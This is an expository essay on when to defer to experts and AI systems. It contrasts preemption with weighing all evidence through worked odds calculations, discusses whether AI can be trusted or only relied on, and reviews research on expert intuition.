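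The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a prominent critic of preemption, proposes a compromise in which people follow the authority except when they are sure that it is wrong. Following Grundmann, Hexsel answers in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that laypeople are often sure of things that are false, often because they know so little about the subject. As with any other cue, being sure is a good enough reason to overrule the source only if people are sure much more often when the source is wrong than when it is right. That is probably the case with the 4,000 pills, but it isn't with the Monty Hall puzzle.

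### People who grew up under a bad authority

Lackey also worries about people in a corrupt community who have learnt to trust the wrong authorities. Grundmann takes up her example of a trusted pastor who tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men. Most people can reject this because they know that many thoughtful people disagree, but people in a community with no outside contact would not know this. Grundmann accepts that they should believe the pastor, and adds that rational beliefs are sometimes false.

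This is hard to accept, because preemption would require people to ignore the evidence that could change their minds. A woman in the congregation has known many women and men, and her experience of them is evidence that the pastor is wrong. If preemption applies, she has to ignore that experience. The rival view, that she should weigh all her evidence, lets her use it, though she may still believe him if he has also shaped how she sees people.

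Preemptionists have a stronger answer than Grundmann's concession. They can ask why she should regard the pastor as an authority at all. The track-record argument applies only to a source that has been right more often than she has. She can check a doctor's predictions against what happens to patients, but nothing comparable shows that the pastor is usually right about the moral worth of women, and his good reputation in the village isn't a track record. This answer also rules out deferring to any other moral authority whose record nobody can check, so Zagzebski, who defends moral and religious authority, would not want to use it.

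Lange thinks that AI systems could trap people more thoroughly. They can influence what people read and believe without anyone noticing, and they don't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. Part of this is a warning about what could happen. But it identifies a problem for the reply about track records, because a person who checks a system's answers only against other things the same system has shown her is in the same position as Roxanne with her fuel gauge.

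Some authorities lie. Lackey describes a gynaecologist who used his position to assault patients for decades, and asks whether a patient must believe him when he says he is performing a standard procedure. Hexsel answers that preemption applies to what an expert believes, and that this man didn't believe what he said. If the patient already has signs that he is abusing her, she has good reason to doubt his sincerity. This answer is less help to a patient who has seen no such signs, but she would be in danger on any view that gives a doctor's word great weight.

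### Belief without reasons of one's own

Another objection is that a person can lose good reasons for a belief when an authority's verdict replaces them. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger argues that preemption has its strangest results when the person and the authority already agree, perhaps even for the same reasons. Suppose a medical student correctly works out that a headache is an emergency, and then hears her professor say the same. It seems odd that she should now base her belief only on the professor's word and no longer on her own good reasons. If she did, and later learned that the professor was reading from the wrong patient's notes, her belief would have lost its only support. Lange, who also credits the objection to Dormandy, thinks it is more serious for AI systems, because many of them return a result without any reasons to replace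 the ones the user gave up.

Grundmann gives two replies. First, a layperson who reaches the right answer may have done so by luck, so it's safer for her to rely on the expert even when they agree. Second, she can still think through her own reasons to understand the subject, even though she no longer uses them to decide what to believe. If her reasoning regularly leads her to what the expert has already said, she has become an expert herself and can start to rely on her own judgment.

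The second reply deals with most of the worry about losing one's understanding. It also suggests that the student should go back to her own reasons to deal with the wrong notes. The first reply is less convincing. It may be safer to rely on the professor than on the student, but it doesn't follow that relying on the professor alone is safer than relying on both. If the student's reasoning is at all independent of the professor's, their agreement makes the diagnosis more likely to be right, just as in the table. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey argues that people should neither always add their own reasons to the authority's verdict nor always replace their reasons with it. That fits the arithmetic, because the value of a person's own opinion depends on how much of it the source has already used.

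### What would end the deference

Even complete deference to a doctor is conditional. Preemption applies only to a source that the person has reason to regard as an authority, and this judgement can change. Zagzebski gives the example of a Catholic who concludes that the Church is wrong about one teaching. He can still treat the Church as an authority on other matters, but the more often he concludes that it is wrong, the less reason he has to think that it is more likely to be right than he is.

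On this view, one should also defer to a source only on questions where it is more reliable than oneself. Grundmann points out that an astrophysicist can predict much better than other people when a comet will return, but is no better at seeing that it has appeared in the night sky. Similarly, the doctor is a better judge than the woman of what her headache means, but not of whether her head still hurts, so she wouldn't have to believe the doctor if told that she was no longer in pain.

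The woman can also have too little evidence that a source is an authority. Grundmann says that his argument assumes strong reasons for regarding someone as an expert. When those reasons are weak, as they often are in real life, the supposed expert's verdict weakens a layperson's own reasons without cancelling them, and she may reject an answer because it seems absurd. The woman has fairly strong reasons to regard the doctor as an expert, since she knows about the doctor's training and licence. If all she knows about the chatbot is that it writes well, she has no reason to let its advice replace her own reasons.

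## The view that every source is evidence to be weighed

On the third view, the woman should use all three opinions about her headache, even though the doctor's is the best. The doctor's opinion is a strong reason to go to hospital and may count for much more than her own feeling or the chatbot's advice, but it doesn't cancel them. Philosophers call this the *total evidence view*, because it requires people to base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

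In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) argues that people should always treat experts as jurors treat expert witnesses, as advisers rather than authorities. Jurors don't have to believe whatever an expert says. The prosecution and the defence often call experts who disagree, and the jurors weigh their testimony along with the other evidence.

Lackey also expects an adviser to be able to answer questions. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague who had no time to go through the test results with her. The oncologist may well know that the diagnosis is right, but she couldn't explain it if the patient asked. Lackey thinks the oncologist shouldn't simply assert the diagnosis, and argues that it is hard to say why not if an expert's word is all the reason a patient needs.

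In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger describes a "Socratic" alternative to preemption in which authorities have a similar role, helping people see how much their own reasons are worth. A good teacher, for example, wants pupils to understand where their reasoning went wrong, not just to drop it and copy down the answer.

In a later survey of the debate, Jäger asks why a layperson should assume that an authority has already considered the layperson's reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, which was probably sensible, but he had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons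 or had simply chosen the usual route.

Critics of preemption disagree about whether it is ever right. Lackey thinks it never is, but Jäger says that he and Katherine Dormandy accept it in some circumstances, such as when a person has no idea of the answer and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

### Weighing sources with odds

*Odds* are another way of writing a probability. If three out of four headaches pass by morning, the odds that a headache will pass by morning are 3 to 1, or 3. Dividing 3 by 3 + 1 turns these odds back into a probability of 75%.

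Under *Bayes' rule*, people update the odds of a claim by multiplying them by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, if a source answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, both when the answer is yes and when it is no, it says "yes" 90% of the time when the answer is yes and 10% of the time when it is no. Its "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of yes by 9, and its "no" divides them by 9. In general, a source with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by p/(1 − p).

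| Accuracy of the source | Multiplies the odds of its answer by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

A source that is right half the time does not change the odds. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal near 100%, since a source that is right 99% of the time multiplies the odds by 11 times as much as one that is right 90% of the time.

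In the earlier example, the source is right 90% of the time and the person 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the odds start at 1 to 1 and the two agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × 7/3, or 21 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If they disagree, the odds that the source is right are 9 ÷ 7/3, or about 3.9 to 1, a probability of about 79%. Counting the 1,000 questions gave the same figures.

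Either way she ends up with the source's answer, just as she would by deferring. Lackey uses this point against the track-record argument. A person can follow an authority every time and still keep her own reasons, as long as the authority's word always outweighs them.

Her confidence differs, and she needs it to decide when to look further. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs £80 and she can pay £10 to settle a question for certain. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of error is above one in eight. Someone who replaces her own opinion with the source's is always 90% confident, so she never pays, and over 1,000 questions her 100 errors cost £8,000. Someone who weighs both opinions pays only for the 340 disagreements, which costs £3,400. She also makes 30 errors on questions where she and the source are both wrong, which cost £2,400 and bring her total to £5,800.

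The woman can weigh all three opinions about her headache in the same way. Suppose the doctor is right about urgency 90% of the time, she is right 70% of the time and the chatbot 60%, and their errors are independent. Starting from even odds, the odds that she needs the hospital tonight are 9 ÷ (7/3) ÷ 1.5, or about 2.6, which is a probability of 72%. Her feeling and the chatbot's opinion have lowered it from 90%, but she should still go, even if it were far lower, because a wasted evening is a small loss compared with an untreated bleed in the brain.

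Odds also explain how a person can reject an absurd answer from a good source. Suppose the patient from the earlier example asks his doctor whether he should take 4,000 pills an hour, and the doctor, who gets 99% of such questions right, says yes. If the odds against that dose being right were a million to one before the doctor answered, they are still about 10,000 to one afterward. Lackey argues that even noticing the advice is outrageous is a form of weighing.

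### When the most reliable source is outvoted

Suppose that a specialist who is right 90% of the time tells the woman to go to hospital, and two other doctors, each right 80% of the time, tell her that she can wait. If the three make their errors independently, the odds that she can wait are 4 × 4 to 9, or 16 to 9, which is 64%. Someone who always followed the most reliable source would follow the specialist here and be wrong more often than right. (If the two doctors tend to make the same mistakes, the second one adds less.)

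Her own opinion, though the least reliable of the four, could then change the answer. If she is right 70% of the time and agrees with the specialist, the odds become 9 × 7/3 to 16, or 21 to 16 in favour of the hospital.

Lackey thinks preemption has no good advice for cases like this. If each authority's word replaces all of a person's other reasons, there seems to be no way to compare one authority's word with another's. Believing both would be contradictory, and suspending judgement would be wrong if one answer had much better support. Preemptionists can say that people should defer to the best authority, but the example of the three doctors shows that this sometimes gives the less likely answer. They can also say that people should defer to the doctors as a group, but someone still has to work out which answer the doctors' opinions support when taken together.

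A person may also be unsure how good a source is, and a modest doubt about its credentials can remove most of its weight. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that not even a perfect adviser deserves absolute trust, because people should not be certain they can pick out good advisers. Suppose the woman is 80% sure that the voice on the phone belongs to a doctor who is right 95% of the time, and thinks it otherwise belongs to someone whose answers are no better than a coin toss. She should then expect the voice to be right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of the time, so its answer multiplies the odds by about 6 instead of 19.

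### Disagreement between equals

The debate about deference assumes that one party knows better, but philosophers have also asked what people should do when neither does. Elga borrows an example in which two friends study the same crime statistics to find out whether the death penalty significantly deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. The friends regard each other as *epistemic peers*, meaning equally good at judging such questions, but they reach opposite conclusions.

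Elga and the American philosopher David Christensen defend the *equal-weight view*, which says that each friend should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own. Calculating the odds supports this if the friends have only their two conflicting opinions to go on. When two sources are each right 80% of the time and disagree, one multiplies the odds by 4 and the other divides them by 4, which leaves the odds where they started.

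Elga argues that giving one's own opinion extra weight leads to absurdity. Suppose one of the friends assumes that she is right in 60% of their disagreements. After 100 disagreements, she will think that she was right in about 60 and her friend in about 40, and conclude that she is the better judge. But she has never checked any of the answers, just as Roxanne tested her fuel gauge only by reading it.

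The equal-weight view has awkward results too, as Elga admits. People disagree with some of their equals on almost every controversial question, so they might have to suspend judgement on nearly everything interesting. Someone with 99 peers would also have to give her own careful thinking only a hundredth of the weight. Counting fewer people as peers can soften these results. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* for a book on disagreement adds that such views seem to undermine themselves, since anyone who holds one should give it up on meeting a peer who firmly rejects it.

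In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal-weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the crime statistics give the claim little support, but both friends misread them and become 90% confident in it. Since they agree, the view gives neither a reason to change, and two misreadings seem to have made a belief reasonable. If only one friend misreads the statistics, the view requires both friends to move towards the middle, including the one who was right. Kelly thinks they should weigh the statistics together with the opinions, so the friend who read them correctly should move less.

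Kelly is right that the statistics still count, but the friends may not be able to follow his advice, because the one who misread the statistics also believes she read them correctly. Until one of them finds a mistake, each has about as much reason to suspect the other as herself, and they can use the equal-weight view to decide how confident to be. Kelly's point is also a reason to recheck the figures together, since that can reveal who made the mistake.

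Sometimes a person does have information that breaks the tie. Lackey (2010), in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance*, points out that people know things about their own mental state that they don't know about anyone else's. A woman who adds up three small numbers may know that she is sober, awake and not joking. If her friend gets a wildly different total, she can reasonably suspect something is wrong with the friend. This works only if she already had very good reason to be confident, as with simple sums. It would help much less with the crime statistics, which a sober and attentive person can easily get wrong.

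### Lange's rule for deferring to AI systems

Lange turns the total evidence view into a rule for AI systems that are reliable enough to count as authorities. A user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of these cases:

- The question falls outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
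- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In all other cases, she should defer.

The woman's chatbot fails this test for several reasons. The doctor is at least as reliable and disagrees with it, and she may have left out something important when she typed her symptoms. As far as she knows, no one has shown it to be reliable at judging how urgent a headache is, so on Lange's account it may not be an authority for her in the first place.

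Lange suggests that a user who has reasons the system didn't consider either give them to the system and ask again or weigh them against its answer. Elga has a more exact proposal for human advisers. He imagines that he has secretly been seeding the clouds, and that a weather forecaster who doesn't know this thinks the chance of rain is 5%. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore it. This combines her skill with his information, but he has to guess how she would respond, and a layperson may guess badly if the new fact is technical.

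Lange's rule is hard to tell apart from preemption in ordinary cases, although he presents it as an alternative. Grundmann's version of preemption already makes exceptions for questions outside the expert's field, evidence that the expert lacks and disagreement between authorities. If a system is biased or keeps making errors, a preemptionist can say that it is no longer an authority. When none of this applies, under both views the user should believe what the system says.

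Lange's rule is closer to preemption than to full weighing. When a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a system that is right 90% of the time, and none of the four conditions applies, she should defer under the rule. If their errors are independent, full weighing would also lead her to accept the system's answer, but with only 79% confidence, which might be low enough to justify a second opinion. The rule has no condition for this case, although Lange treats the system's output as only one reason among others.

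The remaining difference is what users do while they defer. Lange expects them to keep watching for the four conditions and argues that this will help doctors, lawyers and engineers keep their skills, but he offers no measurements. If a system is good enough that the conditions rarely arise, its users may get little practice.

### Bad weighing, double counting and lost time

People may be bad at weighing evidence. Lackey describes experiments that Zagzebski cites in support of preemption. A light flashed green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always chose green, so they were right 75% of the time. People chose green about 75% of the time, as if to match the pattern. If their choices had nothing to do with which colour came next, they would have been right only 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% = 62.5% of the time. Lackey replies that people who weighed the evidence properly would also have chosen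 green every time. That is true, but it doesn't much help people who weigh it badly.

Bias makes this worse, because it can affect the weighing as well as the opinion. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is good at it. If she weighs the colleague's judgement against her own impressions, the attitudes that distorted her impressions may also distort the weighing. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa, who thinks moral advice is useful because it puts an end to this kind of reflection.

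A defender of weighing can answer that a known bias is part of the evidence. The man who badly wants to stay at home is equally likely to feel that his headache is harmless whether or not it is, so his feeling multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them unchanged. But this helps him only if he knows about his bias.

How much a person overestimates her own reliability also matters. If she is right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 80% of the time, she will still side with a 90% source whenever they disagree. She will be overconfident, but her answers will be no less accurate. If she thinks she is right 95% of the time, she will side with herself in every disagreement and get 700 answers right out of 1,000 instead of 900. Preemption wouldn't prevent this error, because someone who ranks herself above the better source wouldn't treat it as an authority. Preemption does help a person who knows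 the right ranking but feels unusually sure of herself in the moment, though she can get the same protection by deciding beforehand not to act on that feeling.

Another objection is that people who weigh every source as evidence will count some evidence twice. Suppose that one in ten people with a headache like the woman's has a bleed, so the odds of a bleed are 1 to 9. A scanner that is right 90% of the time, both for people who have a bleed and for people who don't, then shows a bleed. The odds are now 9 to 9, a 50% chance. She is right to include the rarity of bleeds because the scanner's reading doesn't already reflect it. But a doctor who tells her that she probably has a bleed has normally already considered how rare bleeds are. If the woman then lowers the odds for that reason, she counts the same fact twice.

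This is Constantin and Grundmann's argument for preemption in another form. Jäger replies that "the headache is severe" and "the doctor thinks it's an emergency, partly because it is severe" are different reasons, so it is hard to see why a person couldn't add them. But different reasons can overlap. The cancer patient, for instance, shouldn't count the oncologist and her colleague as two sources, since the oncologist is only repeating what the colleague told her.

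Bayes' rule avoids double counting when applied correctly. Once the woman knows the doctor's verdict, she should ask how much more likely her own reason is if the verdict is right than if it is wrong. In the earlier example of a person whose opinion was an imperfect copy of the source's, it is no more likely, so she should stay at 90% whether or not they agree. If she adjusted her odds by a factor of 7/3 anyway, she would wrongly be 95% confident when they agreed and 79% when they disagreed. Jäger reports Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief together with a further good reason supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone. This holds only if the reason still adds evidence once she knows what the authority believes.

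Weighing also takes time. Jäger quotes Zagzebski, who describes deference as often simply a "strategy for intellectual economy". Weighing every reason before believing a bus timetable would take too long. But a person on the total evidence view can take shortcuts when more weighing wouldn't change what she does. The woman with the headache doesn't need to work out exactly how reliable her hunches are. If her feeling and the chatbot were each as reliable as the doctor, and the starting odds were 50-50, there would still be a 10% chance that she needed the hospital tonight, which is reason enough to go.

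## The view that AI systems can be relied on but not trusted

The philosopher Annette Baier used the possibility of betrayal to separate trust from mere reliance. A friend who promises to look after some books and then sells them betrays their owner, while a shelf that collapses under them only disappoints her. Some philosophers conclude that the woman with the headache can rely on her chatbot as she would on a shelf, acting on its advice if it is accurate enough, but can't trust it as she might trust a friend or a doctor.

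Proponents of this view use "trust" in a narrower sense than expecting a source to be right. People can trust an AI system in the wider sense, as they trust a thermometer. The dispute is about what else trust in a person requires, and whether an AI system could have it.

### What trust adds to reliance

Baier and Karen Jones hold that trust adds an expectation of goodwill to reliance. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes Jones's condition that the trusted person be "directly and favourably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on her. A friend meets this condition if he keeps a secret because he cares about the person who told him, but not if he keeps it only to stay out of trouble.

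Katherine Hawley bases her account of trust on commitment instead of goodwill. She thinks trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. Shelves have no commitments, so people neither trust nor distrust them. Onora O'Neill is more concerned with how to place trust well, which she thinks requires judging competence, honesty and reliability together. Ryan reports that O'Neill also expects competent people with the same evidence to agree about how reliable someone is, but not necessarily about whether to trust them. For instance, former enemies who sign a peace treaty may have to trust each other despite each other's past conduct.

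Ryan borrows an example from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him without trusting him. His motive also limits how far they can rely on him, because his good behaviour so far is a poor guide to what he would do if he thought nobody would find out.

These accounts differ on some ordinary cases. The doctor on the phone may never have met the woman and may give careful advice out of professional habit. On Jones's account, the woman may be relying on the doctor without good grounds for trust, but on Hawley's she can trust the doctor, because doctors take on a commitment to their patients. Hawley's account therefore better explains trust in advice from strangers.

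### Why an AI system may not qualify

Ryan grants that AI systems can meet three conditions for trust. A passenger in a self-driving car can feel confident in the car, believe that it is competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. If these conditions were enough for trust, people could trust AI systems, but the women in Potter's example would also trust their employer. Ryan therefore concludes that the conditions describe only reliance.

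In his view, AI systems can't meet the remaining conditions. They don't care what happens to their users, so they have no goodwill, and they can't bear responsibility for letting someone down. He discusses a story by Herman Tavani about a future self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital urgently, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its software left it no freedom to act differently.

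Ryan writes about systems for narrow tasks and describes a machine's show of emotion as a response that someone programmed in advance. That describes language models poorly, because they learn how to reply from large amounts of text. But a model that has learnt to write "I'm worried about you" may still feel no worry. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) notes that philosophers disagree about whether such systems have mental states, but thinks it reasonable to assume for now that they don't.

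Even if Bell's assumption is wrong, the argument about responsibility could still hold. A small child can care a great deal about a sick parent without being responsible for any medical advice the child gives.

Another argument against trusting AI systems is that many of them reach their answers in ways nobody can fully explain. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) describes a dispute in which Fan thinks this rules out trust, while Baron thinks people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have sound evidence from past cases. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. A source being hard to explain doesn't seem enough to rule out trust, since people trust friends without knowing how those friends' brains work.

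### Trusting the people behind the system

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted people to be able to trust both the technology and the organisations behind it. Ryan does not object to trusting the people and organisations, but he argues that calling the technology trustworthy makes it easier for them to avoid responsibility. Everett and colleagues report a harsher criticism, that such guidelines let companies and governments look responsible without committing to much.

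Andreas Matthias argues that blaming developers can be unfair when a system learns and acts in ways they can't control. Ryan replies that, by that argument, a car manufacturer could refuse responsibility for a crash caused by its own car's software. Companies already have to make sure their products are safe, and he sees no reason to exempt them because a product makes some decisions by itself. He thinks it would be good if this made them more cautious about what they release.

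Everett and colleagues describe a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system assisted them. This is some evidence that AI advice weakens people's sense of responsibility, which is part of Ryan's worry. But it doesn't show that avoiding the word "trust" would have made them feel more responsible.

Scientists face a similar problem when they use AI systems that nobody can fully understand. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the widely held view that researchers depend on trusting colleagues who can take responsibility for their work and tools. She argues that this view doesn't cover opaque AI tools, because nobody can take responsibility for a process that nobody fully understands. *Living with Uncertainty* replies that developers can be responsible for opaque systems, and that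 even entirely human research leaves some uncertainty. A researcher can also test a system on cases with known answers, and her colleagues can hold her responsible for how well she does it.

Placing trust in companies instead of systems also creates a difficulty. Ryan says that eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms but can trust the company, or the people who work there. But suppose a chatbot company tests its product carefully only because it fears lawsuits. Its users then have good grounds to rely on the company but not to trust it, like the women in Potter's example. If users can't tell what motivates the company, the threat of lawsuits may protect them better than hoping that it means well.

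### Whether an AI system can be an expert or an authority

Philosophers disagree in much the same way about expertise. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that even a highly accurate AI system cannot be an expert, because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, a summary of their paper, they allow such systems at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. But a person who successfully uses a system forms a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. They think that people who ask whether to trust AI should ask about this hybrid.

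A radiologist who knows the strengths and weaknesses of a program that reads scans may fit this description. The woman at home with her chatbot doesn't, because neither she nor the chatbot has the understanding that the account requires. Accurate advice could still help her, so even if the account is right about expertise, it doesn't settle whether she should follow the chatbot.

Some philosophers defend trust in AI by comparing it with trust in experts. Laypeople reasonably trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, so perhaps they can also trust AI systems whose workings they can't follow. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) denies that experts and AI systems deserve the same blind trust just because both are partly opaque. One relevant difference is that other doctors can usually follow a doctor's reasoning and object to it, even if the patient can't,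 whereas nobody can fully do this with some AI systems.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show that AI systems can be sources of authority and trust, not to prove that they are experts. They also think that AI is a new kind of case, in which something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede (2022) had drawn a different conclusion from the same mixture of features, arguing that belief in the reliability of AI is justified differently from belief in the reliability of either instruments or experts.

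*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can also rely on human experts without believing them on their authority. For example, a patient might ask a doctor for the relevant studies and then judge the evidence herself.

Majszak and Sartori are right that a source can be much better placed than its user without being an expert. A weather model can predict rain better than most people without understanding it. But Boisseau's objection still matters for how people find out that a source is better placed, because a doctor's training and licence are not evidence that a chatbot is.

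Rico Hauswald defends a broader, functional account of authority. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) explains that, on this account, an AI system can be an authority because its relation to users resembles that of a human authority. It has knowledge they lack, they can't see how it reaches its answers, and they defer to it. Bell reports that Hauswald begins with deference and finds that people also defer to things that have no beliefs or don't tell anyone anything, so an account limited to human advisers leaves out some actual cases of deference.

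In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues against Hauswald that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. This is a good reason not to give a chatbot the standing of a doctor, though it is a weaker reason to ignore its answer, since accountability may motivate people to be careful but isn't the same as being right.

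The word "authority" may also imply more than accuracy. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people base their trust in a machine on their experience with it, and don't usually treat calculators, maps and clocks as epistemic authorities. A calculator is far better than most people at long division, but they can depend on it without regarding it as an adviser.

Bell thinks that redefining authority does little to answer the practical questions. He suggests treating an AI system as if it were a person giving testimony, while remembering that this is only a model. An argument about human advisers can then be applied to an AI system if the system resembles them in the respects the argument depends on. An argument that depends on a doctor's conscience doesn't carry over to a chatbot. But if a patient should discount a doctor's advice because the doctor hasn't seen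 her scan, she should also discount the advice of a chatbot that hasn't seen it, whether or not the chatbot has any beliefs.

### How people judge AI systems

People speak of trusting AI, whatever philosophers conclude. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants thought it made sense to talk about trusting an AI system, but not the moon or a number. Their review finds that people judge AI systems on morality as well as performance. For example, people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see them as less moral than human soldiers, even though the weapons could be more efficient.

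How much morality matters for trust depends on the AI system. Everett and colleagues describe an unreviewed study of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as the AI in Google Maps, and morality was stronger for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

These findings suggest that people don't think of every AI system as a mere tool. They don't refute Ryan, because people can be wrong about what they are dealing with, and Everett and colleagues also treat how people see AI as a separate question from what AI is. Mark Coeckelbergh gives more weight to people's attitudes. He calls what they feel "quasi trust" and thinks it can exist even if the machine lacks the qualities of a trustworthy person. Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced and may mislead people about what the machine can do.

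Accepting that people can trust an AI system does not mean that they should stop checking it. *Caveat usor* (2023) argues that trust should always come with enough vigilance, because any judgement that someone or something is trustworthy can be wrong.

### Blame, redress and the developer's conduct

The dispute may make no difference to how much the woman relies on the chatbot. If the chatbot were as reliable about urgency as the doctor, its answer would count for as much as the doctor's. Ryan quotes Jones's remark that various forms of relying lie between trust and distrust, so someone who accepts Ryan's view can still use AI systems heavily, and can defer to a system or weigh its answer against other evidence.

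The difference is clearer when the advice is wrong. If the doctor wrongly tells the woman to stay at home, she can demand an explanation, and the doctor may have to answer to an employer or a regulator. The chatbot can produce an apology, but it can't pay compensation. She has to seek that from the company that built it or the clinic that offered it to her. If they could shift all responsibility to the chatbot, she would have nobody to claim against. Hauswald's account of authority doesn't imply that they can, because a system can know more than its users while the people who build or provide it remain responsible for it.

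Someone who passes on a machine's advice can also be responsible for it. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who give part of their work to AI remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, although they may sometimes share responsibility with the designers. The same reasoning would apply to a doctor who repeats a chatbot's diagnosis to a patient. It applies less well to the woman, who is asking for advice rather than giving it.

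The developer's conduct and incentives matter before anything goes wrong, because they are evidence about the system. Suppose a new medical chatbot is equally likely to be a good one, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time. One developer runs a single test that good systems pass 90% of the time and poor ones 10% of the time. If the chatbot passes, there is a 90% chance that it is good, so the woman should expect it to be right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87% of the time. Another developer repeats the test until the chatbot passes and announces only the pass. She learns nothing from that announcement, so she should still expect the chatbot to be right only 75% of the time.

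People who think AI systems can be trusted can also use this evidence, but they may be more likely to look for honesty in the chatbot's manner than in the company's testing. The company's conduct matters most when independent tests are scarce or an update has made them out of date. The woman then has to judge the new version partly by how carefully the company has tested earlier ones and by what the company stands to lose if the new one is worse.

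## When intuition is accurate

The examples so far have assumed that the woman with the headache is right about her symptoms 60% or 70% of the time. In real life she doesn't know how often she is right, and psychologists have long disagreed about how much weight hunches like hers deserve. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Gary Klein had looked for ways to get executives to rely on it more. They expected to disagree about many things when they began their joint article, but after several years they agreed about most of them.

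### Army interviews and fire commanders

Kahneman's doubts about intuition go back to the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After field tests and an interview, he felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could tell how well the man would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but the feeling didn't go away. Kahneman called it the *illusion of validity*. In 1969, he and his colleague Amos Tversky asked expert statisticians how many cases various studies would need. The experts, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, relied on intuition and got it wrong, although they knew the rules for calculating the answer.

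ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) describes Klein's first interview with a fire chief, who said "I don't make decisions" and that he just followed protocol. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult fires they had commanded, and identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At fewer than 12% of these points, they found signs that the commander had compared two or more options. At over 80%, he had recognised the situation as typical and known the typical response.

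Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision-making*. A commander sees a familiar kind of fire, and one course of action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in this particular building. If he sees no problem, he gives the order. Otherwise he changes the plan, and he turns to another option only if he can't make the first one work. Only the first step is intuitive, since the imagined run-through is a deliberate check.

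The figures depend on the commanders' memories, and people often can't explain accurately how they reached a decision. To guard against hearing what they expected, Klein and colleagues asked first about deliberate comparisons. But their study looked at how commanders decide and didn't measure how often they are right. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually choose experts by their reputation among colleagues. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn that someone, such as an eloquent astrologer, can reason impressively without getting results.

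### Intuition as recognition

The evidence is better for chess, where ratings are based on who beats whom. Strong players quickly see the most promising moves, which mediocre players often don't even consider. In an experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, chess masters who looked briefly at a board remembered it better than novices did if the position could have come from a real game, but no better if the pieces were placed at random. The masters' advantage came from knowing patterns, and researchers estimate that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 of them.

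One of those researchers, the American psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, wrote that "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On his account, a cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information provides the answer. The expert doesn't have to know what the cue was, just as a small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain how.

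Kahneman and Klein both accept this account and illustrate it with a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. The researchers went through particular cases with them and found a range of cues, some of which were missing from the nursing and medical literature. A few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

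In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), Militello used the same kind of interview to study how nurses recognise a dangerous bowel disease in newborns. A slightly swollen belly means little by itself, and most babies in intensive care show a sign like this at some point. Experienced nurses wait to see whether other signs follow. They usually call a doctor or the nurse in charge if two or more early gut signs appear together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity.

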